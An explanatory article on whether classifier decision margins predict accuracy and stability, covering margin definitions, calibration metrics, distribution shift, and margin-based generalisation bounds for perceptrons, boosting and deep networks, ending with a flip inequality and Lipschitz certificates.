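# Decision margins as predictors of reliability beyond the training distribution

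## What is a decision margin, and what could it predict?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples, called training data. For each input, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class, and its decision is the class with the highest logit. A decision margin measures how far the chosen class is ahead of the next-best class.

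A large margin seems to indicate that a decision is reliable, and most margins take very little computation. Engineers would therefore like to use them to predict how a model will behave on data unlike its training data. Whether this works depends on which margin they compute and what they want to predict.

### Margins in logits and in probabilities

The usual way to turn logits into probabilities is the softmax function. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard form. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

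p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The probabilities sum to 1, and the highest is the model's confidence. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit doesn't change them.

Suppose a network gives a photograph logits of 4 for cat, 2.5 for fox and 0.5 for toad. Dividing each logit's exponential (about 54.6, 12.2 and 1.6) by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The logit margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, is 1.5. The probability gap, the same subtraction on probabilities, is about 0.62. The two measures can rank inputs differently. If the toad logit rises to 2.5, the logit margin stays at 1.5 but the probability gap falls to about 0.54, because toad now has a larger share of the probability.

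Learning theorists often use "margin" for a different quantity. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) defines it as the correct class's score minus the highest other score. This labelled margin is 1.5 if the photograph shows a cat, −1.5 if it shows a fox and −3.5 if it shows a toad, while the logit margin is 1.5 in all three cases. The labelled margin's sign shows whether the model is right, but computing it requires the true label, which nobody has for a new input once the model is in use.

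### Margins as distances

Other margins are distances to the decision boundary, the set of points where the winning class ties with another. A typical network first converts the input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer then scores each class k with a weight vector w_k. In feature space the boundary between two classes is flat, so the distance to it has an exact formula. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write the distance from an input of predicted class i to the boundary with class j as

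(z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖,

and the margin in feature space is the smallest such value over all rivals j. (For ordinary straight-line distance the norm is the ordinary length of the vector.) The nearest boundary may not belong to the runner-up. If the cat and fox weights differ by a vector of length 1, and the cat and toad weights by a vector of length 5, the distances are 1.5 and 0.7, and toad is the closer rival despite its low logit. The logit margin is proportional to this distance only when all the weight vectors are equally far apart.

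The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the decision. For a two-class linear classifier, it is |w·x| / ‖w‖. Wu and Yu (2019) note in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that computing it for deep networks is NP-hard, which in practice makes the exact value infeasible to compute for large models. Researchers estimate it with attacks, algorithms that search for the nearest altered input with a different decision. Any such input an attack finds gives an upper bound on the margin, since a smaller change might exist. The margin also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Ngnawé and colleagues use the largest change to any single pixel value. They call a model margin-consistent when its logit margins rank inputs in the same order as its input margins.

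The table continues the example. Its third column shows the effect of doubling all the weights and offsets in the last layer, which doubles every logit. A forward pass is one run of an input through the network.

| Margin | Logits (4, 2.5, 0.5) | Every logit doubled | What the calculation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1.5 | 3 | One forward pass |
| Probability gap | 0.62 | 0.90 | One forward pass |
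| Labelled margin, if the photograph shows a fox | −1.5 | −3 | One forward pass and the true label |
| Distance in feature space | 0.7 | 0.7 | One forward pass and the last layer's weights |
| Input margin | Not known from the logits | Unchanged | A search over altered inputs |

### The problem of scale

Doubling a model's logits makes it look far more certain but changes none of its decisions, so it makes the same mistakes. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a study of bounds on the error of trained networks, notes that multiplying the top layer's weights by any positive constant multiplies every margin by that constant without changing the error rate. A raw margin of 3 in one model may therefore mean less than a margin of 1.5 in another.

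Bartlett and colleagues trained the same network architecture twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A network that has memorised random labels has learned nothing it can apply to new images, yet the raw labelled margins on the two training sets looked much alike. A difference appeared only after the researchers divided each margin by a measure of how strongly the network's weights can magnify its inputs.

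Logit scale can also make confidence understate accuracy. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, stopped training one classifier's last layer after 50 steps. This version was right on 79% of images with an average confidence of 0.26, while the fully trained version was right on 92% with an average confidence of 0.96. Dividing all logits by a well-chosen constant, known as temperature scaling, can correct much of this mismatch. The problem is milder within a single model, because scaling all its logits by the same factor doesn't change the order of its logit margins.

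### Language models as classifiers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax, so choosing the next token is classification with a very long list of classes. Every margin above also applies here, with two complications. First, the program running the model may draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so the output is not always the top-scoring token. Second, several tokens may be equally acceptable, so a small gap between the scores of "big" and "large" is little evidence about whether the sentence is true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that token probabilities reflect how plausible a continuation is under the training data and need not relate to the task.

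### How data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Formally, the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y changes, and the kinds of shift differ in which part of that distribution changes.

The inputs may change while the right answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. For language models, the change can be as small as typos in the prompts, which cut accuracy on one task from 96% to 80% in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025).

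In label shift, class frequencies change while each class looks the same as before. Kalita and Singh used retinal scans in which 8% of the training images showed drusen (deposits under the retina), while the test images were split equally among four diagnoses. One of their models, trained on data in which drusen was rare, identified only 12% of the drusen cases.

The relation between input and label may also change (concept shift). The survey's example is the question of which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model whose training ended before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain when the right answer has become Inter Miami. No refinement of the margin can detect this change, because the same model gives the same question the same logits, and therefore the same margin, even though its answer is now wrong.

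Finally, an input may belong to a class that was absent from training, as when a car built for European roads encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The model then cannot give the correct answer, so any margin it produces favours a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves the term "semantic shift" for this case, but Hodge and colleagues also apply it to changed definitions, and they illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class.

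### What a margin might predict

People first hoped that a model's margins on its training examples would indicate its overall accuracy on new examples from the same source. When the distribution shifts, an engineer might want to know whether a decision will stay the same if its input changes, what share of a new unlabelled batch the model will get right, or which answers in that batch are wrong. For language models, the engineer might also want to know whether an output will be unsafe.

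Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the others. Margin is linked to stability geometrically, because a decision far from the boundary takes a large change to flip. Correctness depends on the true label, which is not used to compute a logit margin. On the retinal scans, one of Kalita and Singh's models kept its decision in 91% of trials after mild edits such as blurring or brightening, but only 63% of its decisions were right. Output that is both stable and accurate can still be unsafe, as with instructions for making a poison.

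### Scoring a predictor

Researchers judge margins with a few standard statistics. One is AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups, such as correct and incorrect predictions. It is the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) includes nine toy predictions. Six are correct, with confidences of 0.58, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.85, and three are wrong, with confidences of 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 11 of the 18 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, which gives an AUROC of 0.61.

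Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. If a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy in B_m − average confidence in B_m|.

Pavlovic's nine predictions fall into three of five equal-width bins. The top bin holds three predictions with an average confidence of 0.87. Two of them are correct, so average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.20. Averaging this gap with the smaller gaps in the other two bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each, gives an ECE of about 0.10.

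That figure depends on how the predictions are binned. With ten bins it rises to about 0.18, or to 0.24 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above. Binning also affects results on real data. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test differed by about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence score is useless for finding errors. Pavlovic describes a model that labels every image "cat" with confidence 0.7 in a set where 70% are cats. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC for finding errors is 0.5 because every prediction has the same confidence.

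Rank correlation compares two orderings, for example models ordered by average margin and by accuracy under shift. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's version counts the pairs on which the orderings agree, subtracts those on which they disagree, and divides by the total number of pairs. If two orderings of four models differ only in one swapped neighbouring pair, they agree on five of the six pairs, and the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Spearman's version correlates the rank numbers. Neither version depends on the scale of the scores, which makes both suitable for margins.

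### The baseline to beat

Ordinary test accuracy often predicts a model's behaviour under shift already, so a margin that correlates highly with that behaviour is not necessarily useful. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data across thousands of models. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected set of similar photographs, a straight line through the suitably rescaled accuracies explained 99.7% of the variation. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images from later years.

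In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used this trend to define effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the trend predicts from its ordinary test score. This takes into account where each model started. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 76% under shift is still more accurate on the shifted data than one that falls from 80% to 75%, but its ordinary test score was 10 points higher.

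Kalita and Singh conclude that a score computed on ordinary data must predict better than ordinary accuracy does. Their own candidate, which measured how steady predictions stay under mild edits, failed that test. Across 13 models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on corrupted images with a Spearman correlation of 0.99, and the steadiness score added almost nothing once they controlled for accuracy. The score's correlation with effective robustness was 0.79, but it dropped to 0.19 after they removed one badly calibrated model and refitted the trend.

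The baseline predicts poorly in some cases, and a margin would be most useful there. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue samples scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on samples from a new hospital. A positive correlation overall can also hide a negative one within a subset of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training. More accurate models did better overall (correlation 0.86), but within a subset of about three quarters of the images the correlation was −0.60. They had searched for the subset with the lowest correlation, so this is a worst case, but they tested it on models not used in the search.

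Test accuracy is also a single number per model, so it cannot show which individual answers are wrong. For that task, the baseline a margin has to beat is the model's plain confidence. Accuracy is not much help in predicting how well a model detects new classes either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), more accurate image classifiers were only slightly better at flagging unfamiliar inputs (Spearman 0.38), and above about 76% accuracy, detection tended to get worse as accuracy rose. Some of the training recipes used for the most accurate models had narrowed the range of the highest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

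## Do large margins predict accuracy on new data of the same kind?

Mathematicians have proved that large margins on training examples limit the errors that linear classifiers and weighted votes make on new examples from the same source, and their bounds are now close to the best possible. The corresponding bounds for deep networks are too loose to serve as guarantees. Most of the evidence for deep networks comes from experiments, and the results depend heavily on how researchers trained the networks. All of this work uses labelled margins, which researchers can compute because training examples come with labels.

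### Linear classifiers

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, is a two-class linear classifier that learns from one example at a time. Each example has an input x and a label y of +1 or −1. The perceptron keeps a weight vector w, initially zero, and predicts the sign of w·x. It adds y·x to w after each mistake and otherwise leaves w unchanged.

Suppose no input is longer than R, and some unit vector u separates the examples with margin γ, so that y(u·x) is at least γ for every input x with label y. The perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many examples it receives. Albert Novikoff published the standard proof in 1962. The perceptron's weight vector w starts at zero, and each mistake raises w·u by at least γ, so after k mistakes w·u is at least kγ. Each mistake also raises the squared length of w by at most R², because y(w·x) is never positive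 when the perceptron is wrong. After k mistakes, w is no longer than √k·R. Since w·u cannot exceed the length of w, kγ ≤ √k·R, so k ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1, a margin of 0.1 allows at most 100 mistakes and a margin of 0.5 allows at most four. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If the examples are drawn independently from one source, the bound also limits the expected error on new data from that source. For example, if the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes on 10,000 examples, the weight vectors it held along the way have an expected error of at most 1%, on average, on the next example.

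The perceptron stops at any boundary that separates the data, whereas a support vector machine finds the one with the largest margin. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) gives the usual formulation, which minimises ‖w‖² while keeping y(w·x) at 1 or more for every training example. The margin is then 1/‖w‖. Real data rarely separates perfectly, so a "soft" version lets some examples fall below 1 and adds a penalty for each to the quantity being minimised.

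Engineers often run these machines on transformed inputs with a huge or even infinite number of dimensions, where one would expect a linear classifier to fit noise. The bounds help to explain why it often doesn't. If all m training examples have margin at least θ, the error on new examples is at most of order

(R/θ)² · ln m / m,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For R/θ = 10 and m = 10,000 this is about 0.09 before constants, and halving the margin raises it to about 0.37. Grønlund and colleagues also constructed data on which some classifier with these margins really does have an error of this order, so nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor without using other information.

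### Voting classifiers

Boosting combines many weak "base" classifiers into one weighted vote. These are often decision trees, which classify an input through a sequence of simple tests. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, adds base classifiers one at a time and trains each with more emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. If the weights sum to 1, an example's margin is the total weight of the votes for the right label minus the total weight of the votes for the wrong one, so it lies between −1 and 1.

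In 1998 Schapire and colleagues reported something odd. AdaBoost's accuracy on test data often kept improving after it already classified every training example correctly, although each extra round made the classifier more complicated. They noticed that the training margins were still growing, and they proved a bound that connects the two. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, restate it. Let H be a finite set of base classifiers, |H| their number and m the number of training examples, drawn independently from one distribution. With high probability, every weighted vote over H satisfies, for every θ between 0 and 1,

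true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + c · √( ln m · ln|H| / (θ² m) ),

where c is a constant and a small term for the chance of failure is left out.

With 10,000 examples and 1,000 base classifiers, the square-root term is about 0.80 at θ = 0.1, so the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing, which has an error of 0.5. At θ = 0.5 the term is about 0.16. But a larger θ raises the first term, because more training examples have margins at or below θ, so the bound is useful only for a classifier with large margins on nearly all its training data.

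The proof approximates the full vote with a smaller one, made by drawing N base classifiers at random, with probabilities equal to their voting weights, and giving each draw one equal vote. For any input, the scores of the two votes differ by more than θ/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−θ²N/8). When the margins are large, a small vote can therefore replace the full one, even if the full one is complicated. About ln m/θ² draws are enough, which is roughly 920 at θ = 0.1 but only 37 at θ = 0.5. At most |H|^N different small votes exist, and the fewer there are, the less likely it is that one of them fits the training data by luck.

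### The dispute over boosting

The statistician Leo Breiman soon gave reasons to doubt this explanation. He first proved a sharper bound for votes in which every training example has margin at least θ. This bound has no square root, so in the example above the term at θ = 0.5 falls from 0.16 to about 0.025. Since the bound depends on the smallest margin, he designed an algorithm, Arc-GV, that provably maximises it, which AdaBoost does not. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) recounts that Arc-GV produced a larger minimum margin than AdaBoost, and larger margins overall, but AdaBoost had the lower test error.

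Lev Reyzin and Schapire replied in 2006 that the comparison had been unfair. When they repeated the experiments, Arc-GV built deeper trees than AdaBoost. Deeper trees amount to a larger set H, and the bound gets worse as H grows. They then restricted both algorithms to stumps, which are trees with a single test. With stumps, AdaBoost had both the better distribution of margins and the lower test error. This result agrees with the theory, but it means that margins from two classifiers are only comparable if their base classifiers are equally complex.

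In 2013 Wei Gao and Zhi-Hua Zhou proved a bound that covers both earlier ones. If q is the share of training examples with margin at most θ, and A is ln m · ln|H| / (θ² m), their bound on the error has the form q + c(√(qA) + A). It reduces to Breiman's bound when q is zero and to roughly the 1998 bound when q is large. It is called the k-th margin bound because one can set θ to the k-th smallest training margin, for any k.

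This bound failed a practical test. Grønlund and colleagues compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used program for gradient boosting. In gradient boosting, trees output graded values and not just votes for or against. They ran both algorithms for 200 rounds with trees of the same size.

| Data set | Mean margin, AdaBoost | Mean margin, LightGBM | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
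| Forest Cover | 0.170 | 0.028 | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Boone | 0.311 | 0.082 | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Higgs | 0.075 | 0.018 | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.148 | 0.142 | 26.8% | 26.0% |

LightGBM had a smaller mean margin and a lower test error than AdaBoost in every comparison. Reyzin and Schapire's reply, that deeper trees can cancel the benefit of larger margins, doesn't explain this result, because LightGBM's trees were at least as deep as AdaBoost's on every data set.

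This happened because most of LightGBM's trees have almost no effect on most examples. On Forest Cover, only about 1 in 5,000 tree predictions had an absolute value above 0.95, on a scale where every AdaBoost tree outputs exactly 1 or −1. Suppose the first tree correctly outputs 1 for some example and the next nine output 0, all with equal weight. The example's margin drops from 1 to 0.1, and the factor 1/θ² in the bound rises from 1 to 100, although the nine trees don't change the predicted class.

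Grønlund and colleagues proved a bound that corrects for this. It multiplies 1/θ² by a measure of how far the individual trees' outputs lie from the output of the whole vote, but the result can't fall below 1/θ. If every training example is like the one above, the penalty is 10 instead of 100. On Forest Cover, the measure was 0.97 for AdaBoost and 0.025 for LightGBM. With the correction, the theory matched the observed test errors much better on all four data sets. However, the researchers designed the bound after seeing the puzzle, and they don't regard the match as proof that theirs is the only explanation.

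Two papers from 2025 tightened the theory further. Larsen and Schalburg improved the logarithmic factors in Gao and Zhou's bound. In the running example, with θ = 0.5 and 10% of training examples at or below that margin, the 1998 bound adds about 0.16 to the 10%, Gao and Zhou's adds about 0.08 and the new one adds about 0.05, all before constants. An earlier lower bound has the same form as the new bound, so only the constants remain unsettled over almost the whole range of cases.

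Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, prove a nearly optimal error bound for infinite sets of base classifiers. The bound depends on the set's VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. If every base classifier beats guessing by at least γ, AdaBoost eventually gives every training example a margin of order γ. With m training examples, its error on new data is then at most of order d/(γ²m), multiplied by a logarithm and a smaller factor. The logarithm is unavoidable for AdaBoost on some data, but a majority vote of three AdaBoost classifiers, each trained on its own sample, removes it from the average error. Large margins on the training set therefore don't guarantee the best achievable error, even in the setting where the theory works best.

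"Tight" in these results means that in the worst case, for some data distribution and some set of base classifiers, the error is that large. A particular classifier may do far better on a particular data set, as LightGBM did. LightGBM's trees output graded values, so they also fall outside Larsen and Schalburg's theorem, which covers only base classifiers that output 1 or −1.

### Normalising margins in deep networks

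In a vote, the weights can be rescaled to sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the margins. A deep network has no such natural scale, and the effect of larger weights compounds from layer to layer. In a three-layer network with no offsets and an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling all the weights multiplies every margin by eight. Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, correct for this by dividing each margin by the product of the layers' norms, which also grows by a factor of eight, so the normalised margin stays the same.

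Bartlett and colleagues (2017) used the same idea to prove that a network's error is at most the share of training examples with margin at most θ, plus a term that grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by θ and shrinks as the number of examples increases. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. For deep networks of practical size, such bounds are typically too large to guarantee anything. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, recommend reading them as diagnostics for comparing networks.

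Margins have had some success as diagnostics of test accuracy. Banburski and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell cars from birds. The networks had the same architecture and settings except for the spread of their initial random weights, which led to different test errors. They sorted each network's normalised training margins into a curve and measured the area under it. When they grouped the networks in tens, a larger area went with a lower test error. Networks with more training examples close to the smallest margin had higher test errors. This was a favourable test, though, because only one setting varied.

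In another experiment, the same group waited until a network classified all 50,000 training examples correctly, then began removing examples, keeping those with the smallest margins. They could cut the set to 200 examples without hurting the test accuracy of a well-performing network. Late in training, then, accuracy depends mostly on the examples nearest the boundary. These examples differed from run to run, so a small margin was not a fixed property of an image.

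Dividing by weight norms is meant to remove the effect of weight scale on the margin, but it can also introduce that effect. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before such a layer changes neither the output nor the raw margin, but it doubles the product of norms and so halves the normalised margin. Zhang and Louis proved that this can happen over a whole training run. For a network whose output doesn't depend on the overall size of its weights, they describe two training schedules that produce identical functions at every step, while the weights in one run grow exponentially relative to those in the other. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights will differ between the two runs, although their test errors are the same. Banburski and colleagues had dealt with normalisation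 layers by using those layers' own norms, together with the norm of the last layer.

### Margins at several layers

The most successful margin-based predictor for deep networks doesn't use weight norms at all. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, set out to predict the generalisation gap, which is a network's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. They estimated how far each training example lies from the decision boundary at several layers of the network. At a given layer the estimate is

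(z_i − z_j) / ‖∇z_i − ∇z_j‖,

where z_i is the logit of the true class, z_j is the highest logit among the other classes, and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the signals at that layer. The formula treats the rest of the network as if it were linear. At the features just before the last layer this is exactly true, and the expression equals the feature-space distance between two classes.

These distances have their own scale problem, because doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's doubles the distances measured between them without changing the network's outputs. The researchers therefore divided each distance by the overall spread of the training examples' signals at that layer. They summarised the distances at the input and at each of three hidden layers with five numbers (the median, the two quartiles and two limits that exclude outliers), which gave 20 numbers per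 network. A linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers then predicted the gap.

They tested the method on three pools of networks. The first contained 216 plain convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, some with 20% of the labels deliberately wrong. The second contained 216 residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, trained on the same images. The third contained 324 residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The table gives R² on networks left out of the regression. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the predictions are worse than guessing the average gap for every network.

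| Predictor | Plain networks, CIFAR-10 | Residual networks, CIFAR-10 | Residual networks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Best single layer, normalised | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Output margins normalised by spectral norms | 0.70 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Input margins estimated from gradients | Negative | Negative | Negative |

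Using several layers helped most for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, where the best single layer explained only a third of the variation. Normalisation helped in all three pools, but less than one might expect from the theory.

These results are impressive but need qualification. The regression learned its 20 coefficients from networks whose gaps were already known, so the results don't show that larger margins always mean a smaller gap. The researchers also trained each configuration two or three times and split the pools at random, so many test networks had the same configuration as a network used for fitting. Finally, a small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy. To get a wide range of gaps, the researchers restrained some networks so strongly that their training accuracy fell, which can shrink the gap without improving accuracy on new data.

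In 2020 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a competition on the same problem. Entrants wrote programs that scored trained networks using only the networks and their training data, and the organisers ran the programs on networks the entrants had not seen. The winning entry, by Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, scored networks by the quality of their internal features, including how cleanly those features cluster by class.

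In *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* (2023), Coenraad Mouton, Marthinus Theunissen and Marelie Davel tested input margins on the competition's networks and confirmed that ordinary input margins are generally poor predictors. The smallest change that flips a decision often looks like faint noise, which real images seldom contain. When the researchers searched for the smallest change only along directions in which the training data varies widely, input margins became good predictors and mostly did better than hidden-layer margins.

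*The Missing Margin* (2023), by the same group, studied networks trained on partly corrupted data. Some kinds of training example had consistently small margins but affected accuracy on new data in different ways. A mislabelled picture of a cat, for example, lies among correctly labelled cats, so any boundary that fits it must pass close to it. The average training margin therefore depends on the layout and quality of the data as well as the quality of the network.

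Which layers matter may depend on the task. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) examines networks that detect whether someone has pasted part of one photograph into another. Across 20 domains, margins correlated clearly with the generalisation gap at the first and last of the layers studied, but not at the layers in between. This is evidence against a general rule that hidden layers carry the most information.

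### Unstable correlations

A measure can predict the gap well in one collection of networks and fail in another. A 2020 benchmark led by Yiding Jiang compared about 40 measures, and many of the traditional ones based on weight norms were unreliable. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues showed that year that even the favourable results could depend on the experimental conditions. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with three types of image network trained on CIFAR-10.

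They compared networks that differed in only one training setting, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Within each group, they computed Kendall's rank correlation between a measure and the gap, then averaged the correlations over the groups. One measure was the inverse of the logit margin at the 10th percentile of the training data, which should correlate positively with the gap if small margins go with large gaps.

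The average correlation was 0.05, which is close to no relation, but it combines two opposite effects. When only the learning rate varied, the correlation was 0.36, so networks with larger margins tended to have smaller gaps, as the theory would suggest. The correlation was −0.22 when only weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) varied, so larger margins tended to go with larger gaps. A likely reason for the reversal is that a stronger penalty shrinks both the logits and the gap, in which case the raw margin mainly reflects the penalty's strength. A simple correction for scale didn't help, as the total weight norm divided by the margin had an average correlation of 0.00.

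Other measures were not much better. The highest average correlation with the ordinary gap was 0.19, for a measure of how much the training loss rises under small changes to the weights. The margin measure's correlation with the gap rose to 0.19 when Nakai and colleagues replaced the ordinary test images with corrupted ones, but part of that gap comes from training accuracy. Its correlation with the drop from ordinary to corrupted test accuracy was 0.10. These results show that the plain logit margin is a poor guide to which of several similar networks will do best on new data. They don't refute the 2018 predictor, which used normalised distances at four layers and learned coefficients.

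Zhang and Louis looked for instability in another way. They changed a training setting that barely affects test error and checked whether a measure changed too. One such measure is the path norm, which adds up the strength of all the routes through a network. For a 50-layer network trained on small pictures of clothing, the path norm started near 100,000 under one standard training algorithm and was around 0.1 under another with the same learning rate. Reducing the second algorithm's learning rate tenfold brought it back above 100,000. Dividing the path norm by the training margin did not remove swings of this kind.

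The inverse margin alone was steadier, but it still sometimes depended on the training algorithm. In one pair of experiments, it fell smoothly as the training set grew under one algorithm but had a bump at around 1,000 examples under the other, even though the two networks had similar test accuracy throughout. During a single training run, however, it behaved nearly the same way under both algorithms, falling quickly and then levelling off.

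The choice of algorithm influences what a network learns, and Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to that choice when the predictions change. They object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when test error hardly changes. This objection seems fair, since an engineer who compares two networks by such a measure would mostly be comparing their training settings.

### Where the proofs need a single distribution

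All the bounds for support vector machines and voting classifiers assume that the training examples and the new examples come from the same distribution. The proof of the 1998 bound shows exactly where this is needed. Once it has replaced the full vote with a small one, it must relate the small vote's margins on the training sample to its margins over the whole distribution. Larsen and Schalburg set out the step. Hoeffding's inequality says that an average over m independent draws is unlikely to be far from the mean of the distribution that produced them. Applying it to each of the |H|^N possible small votes, and adding up the chances of failure, gives a difference of at most order

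√(N · ln|H| / m)

for all of them at once. Setting N to about ln m/θ² then produces the square root in the bound.

Suppose the training data comes from a distribution P and the new data from a different distribution Q. Hoeffding's inequality still relates the training sample to P, but nothing relates P to Q. Høgsgaard and Larsen's proof fails for the same reason. It uses an imaginary second sample, called a ghost set, of the same size as the training set to represent new data. Because both samples come from P, the error on the ghost set is very unlikely to be much larger than the share of training examples with small margins. If the ghost set came from Q, the proof would put no limit on its error.

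The bound then has an extra term, the difference between the classifier's error on the new distribution Q and its error on the training distribution P. Training margins don't limit this term. Suppose a classifier has a 2% error on P, and 30% of the new data is of a kind that never occurs under P, while the rest is distributed like the training data. The classifier could be wrong on every unfamiliar input, which would make its error on Q 0.7 × 2% + 30% = 31.4%. Larger training margins could reduce the 2% error on familiar inputs, but they wouldn't reduce the 30% that comes from unfamiliar ones.

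The part of the proof that concerns the margin itself still holds. The small vote approximates the full vote on any input, whatever its source, because the only randomness in that step is in the choice of base classifiers. A vote with a large margin on an unfamiliar input is therefore still, in effect, a simple vote. But without the link between P and Q, we can no longer infer from this how often the vote is right.

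The perceptron's mistake bound is unusual because it doesn't assume that the examples come from a distribution. It holds even if their source changes halfway through, provided that a single vector u separates all the examples, including future ones, with margin γ. We can't tell from the training examples whether such a vector exists. None does if a later input is identical to an earlier one but has the opposite label. The perceptron also receives the correct label after each mistake, which a deployed classifier usually doesn't. Any guarantee about a fixed classifier after a shift requires a limit on the shift itself, for instance an assumption that each input moves no more than a certain distance.

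## Does a large margin mean a prediction will survive a changed input?

A decision with a large logit margin will survive any input change that moves the logits only a little. But the margin doesn't show how far a given change will move them, and for ordinary networks the provable limits on that movement are usually too loose to use. Logit margins are more informative in networks trained to resist attacks, where they show fairly well which inputs have the predictions that are easiest to flip. But resistance to small, deliberate changes gives little protection against the larger changes that arise naturally.

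### The flip inequality

Kalita and Singh proved an inequality that holds for any classifier that chooses the highest logit. Suppose someone alters an input, perhaps by blurring a photograph, and the logits change from z to z + Δ. The vector Δ is the logit displacement, and ‖Δ‖ is its ordinary length. If the decision changes, then

m ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where m is the logit margin before the change.

To prove this, let a be the original class and b the class that overtakes it. Before the change, a led b by at least m, because b scored no higher than the runner-up. After the change, b is level or ahead, so (z_a + Δ_a) − (z_b + Δ_b) ≤ 0. Therefore m ≤ z_a − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a. This difference can't exceed |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|, which is at most √2 times the length of Δ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

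The photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 2.5 for fox and 0.5 for toad has a margin of 1.5, so only a displacement of the logits by at least 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, can change the decision. Lowering cat and raising fox by 0.75 each is a displacement of exactly that length and is enough, so the inequality would be false with any constant smaller than √2. *FragileFlow* (2026) has a version for the labelled margin that limits the change in each score separately. If no score moves by more than ε, the labelled margin falls by at most 2ε, so a correct answer with a labelled margin above 2ε stays correct.

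A large displacement doesn't always change the decision. For example, adding 10 to all three logits gives a displacement of about 17 but leaves the decision the same. Measuring Δ also requires running the altered input through the network, which already reveals the new decision. Predicting stability from the margin alone therefore requires a limit on the displacement in advance.

### Certificates from limits on sensitivity

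One such limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the logits never move by more than L times the distance the input moves. If the input moves by at most ε, the displacement is at most Lε, and the decision can't change as long as

m > √2 · L · ε.

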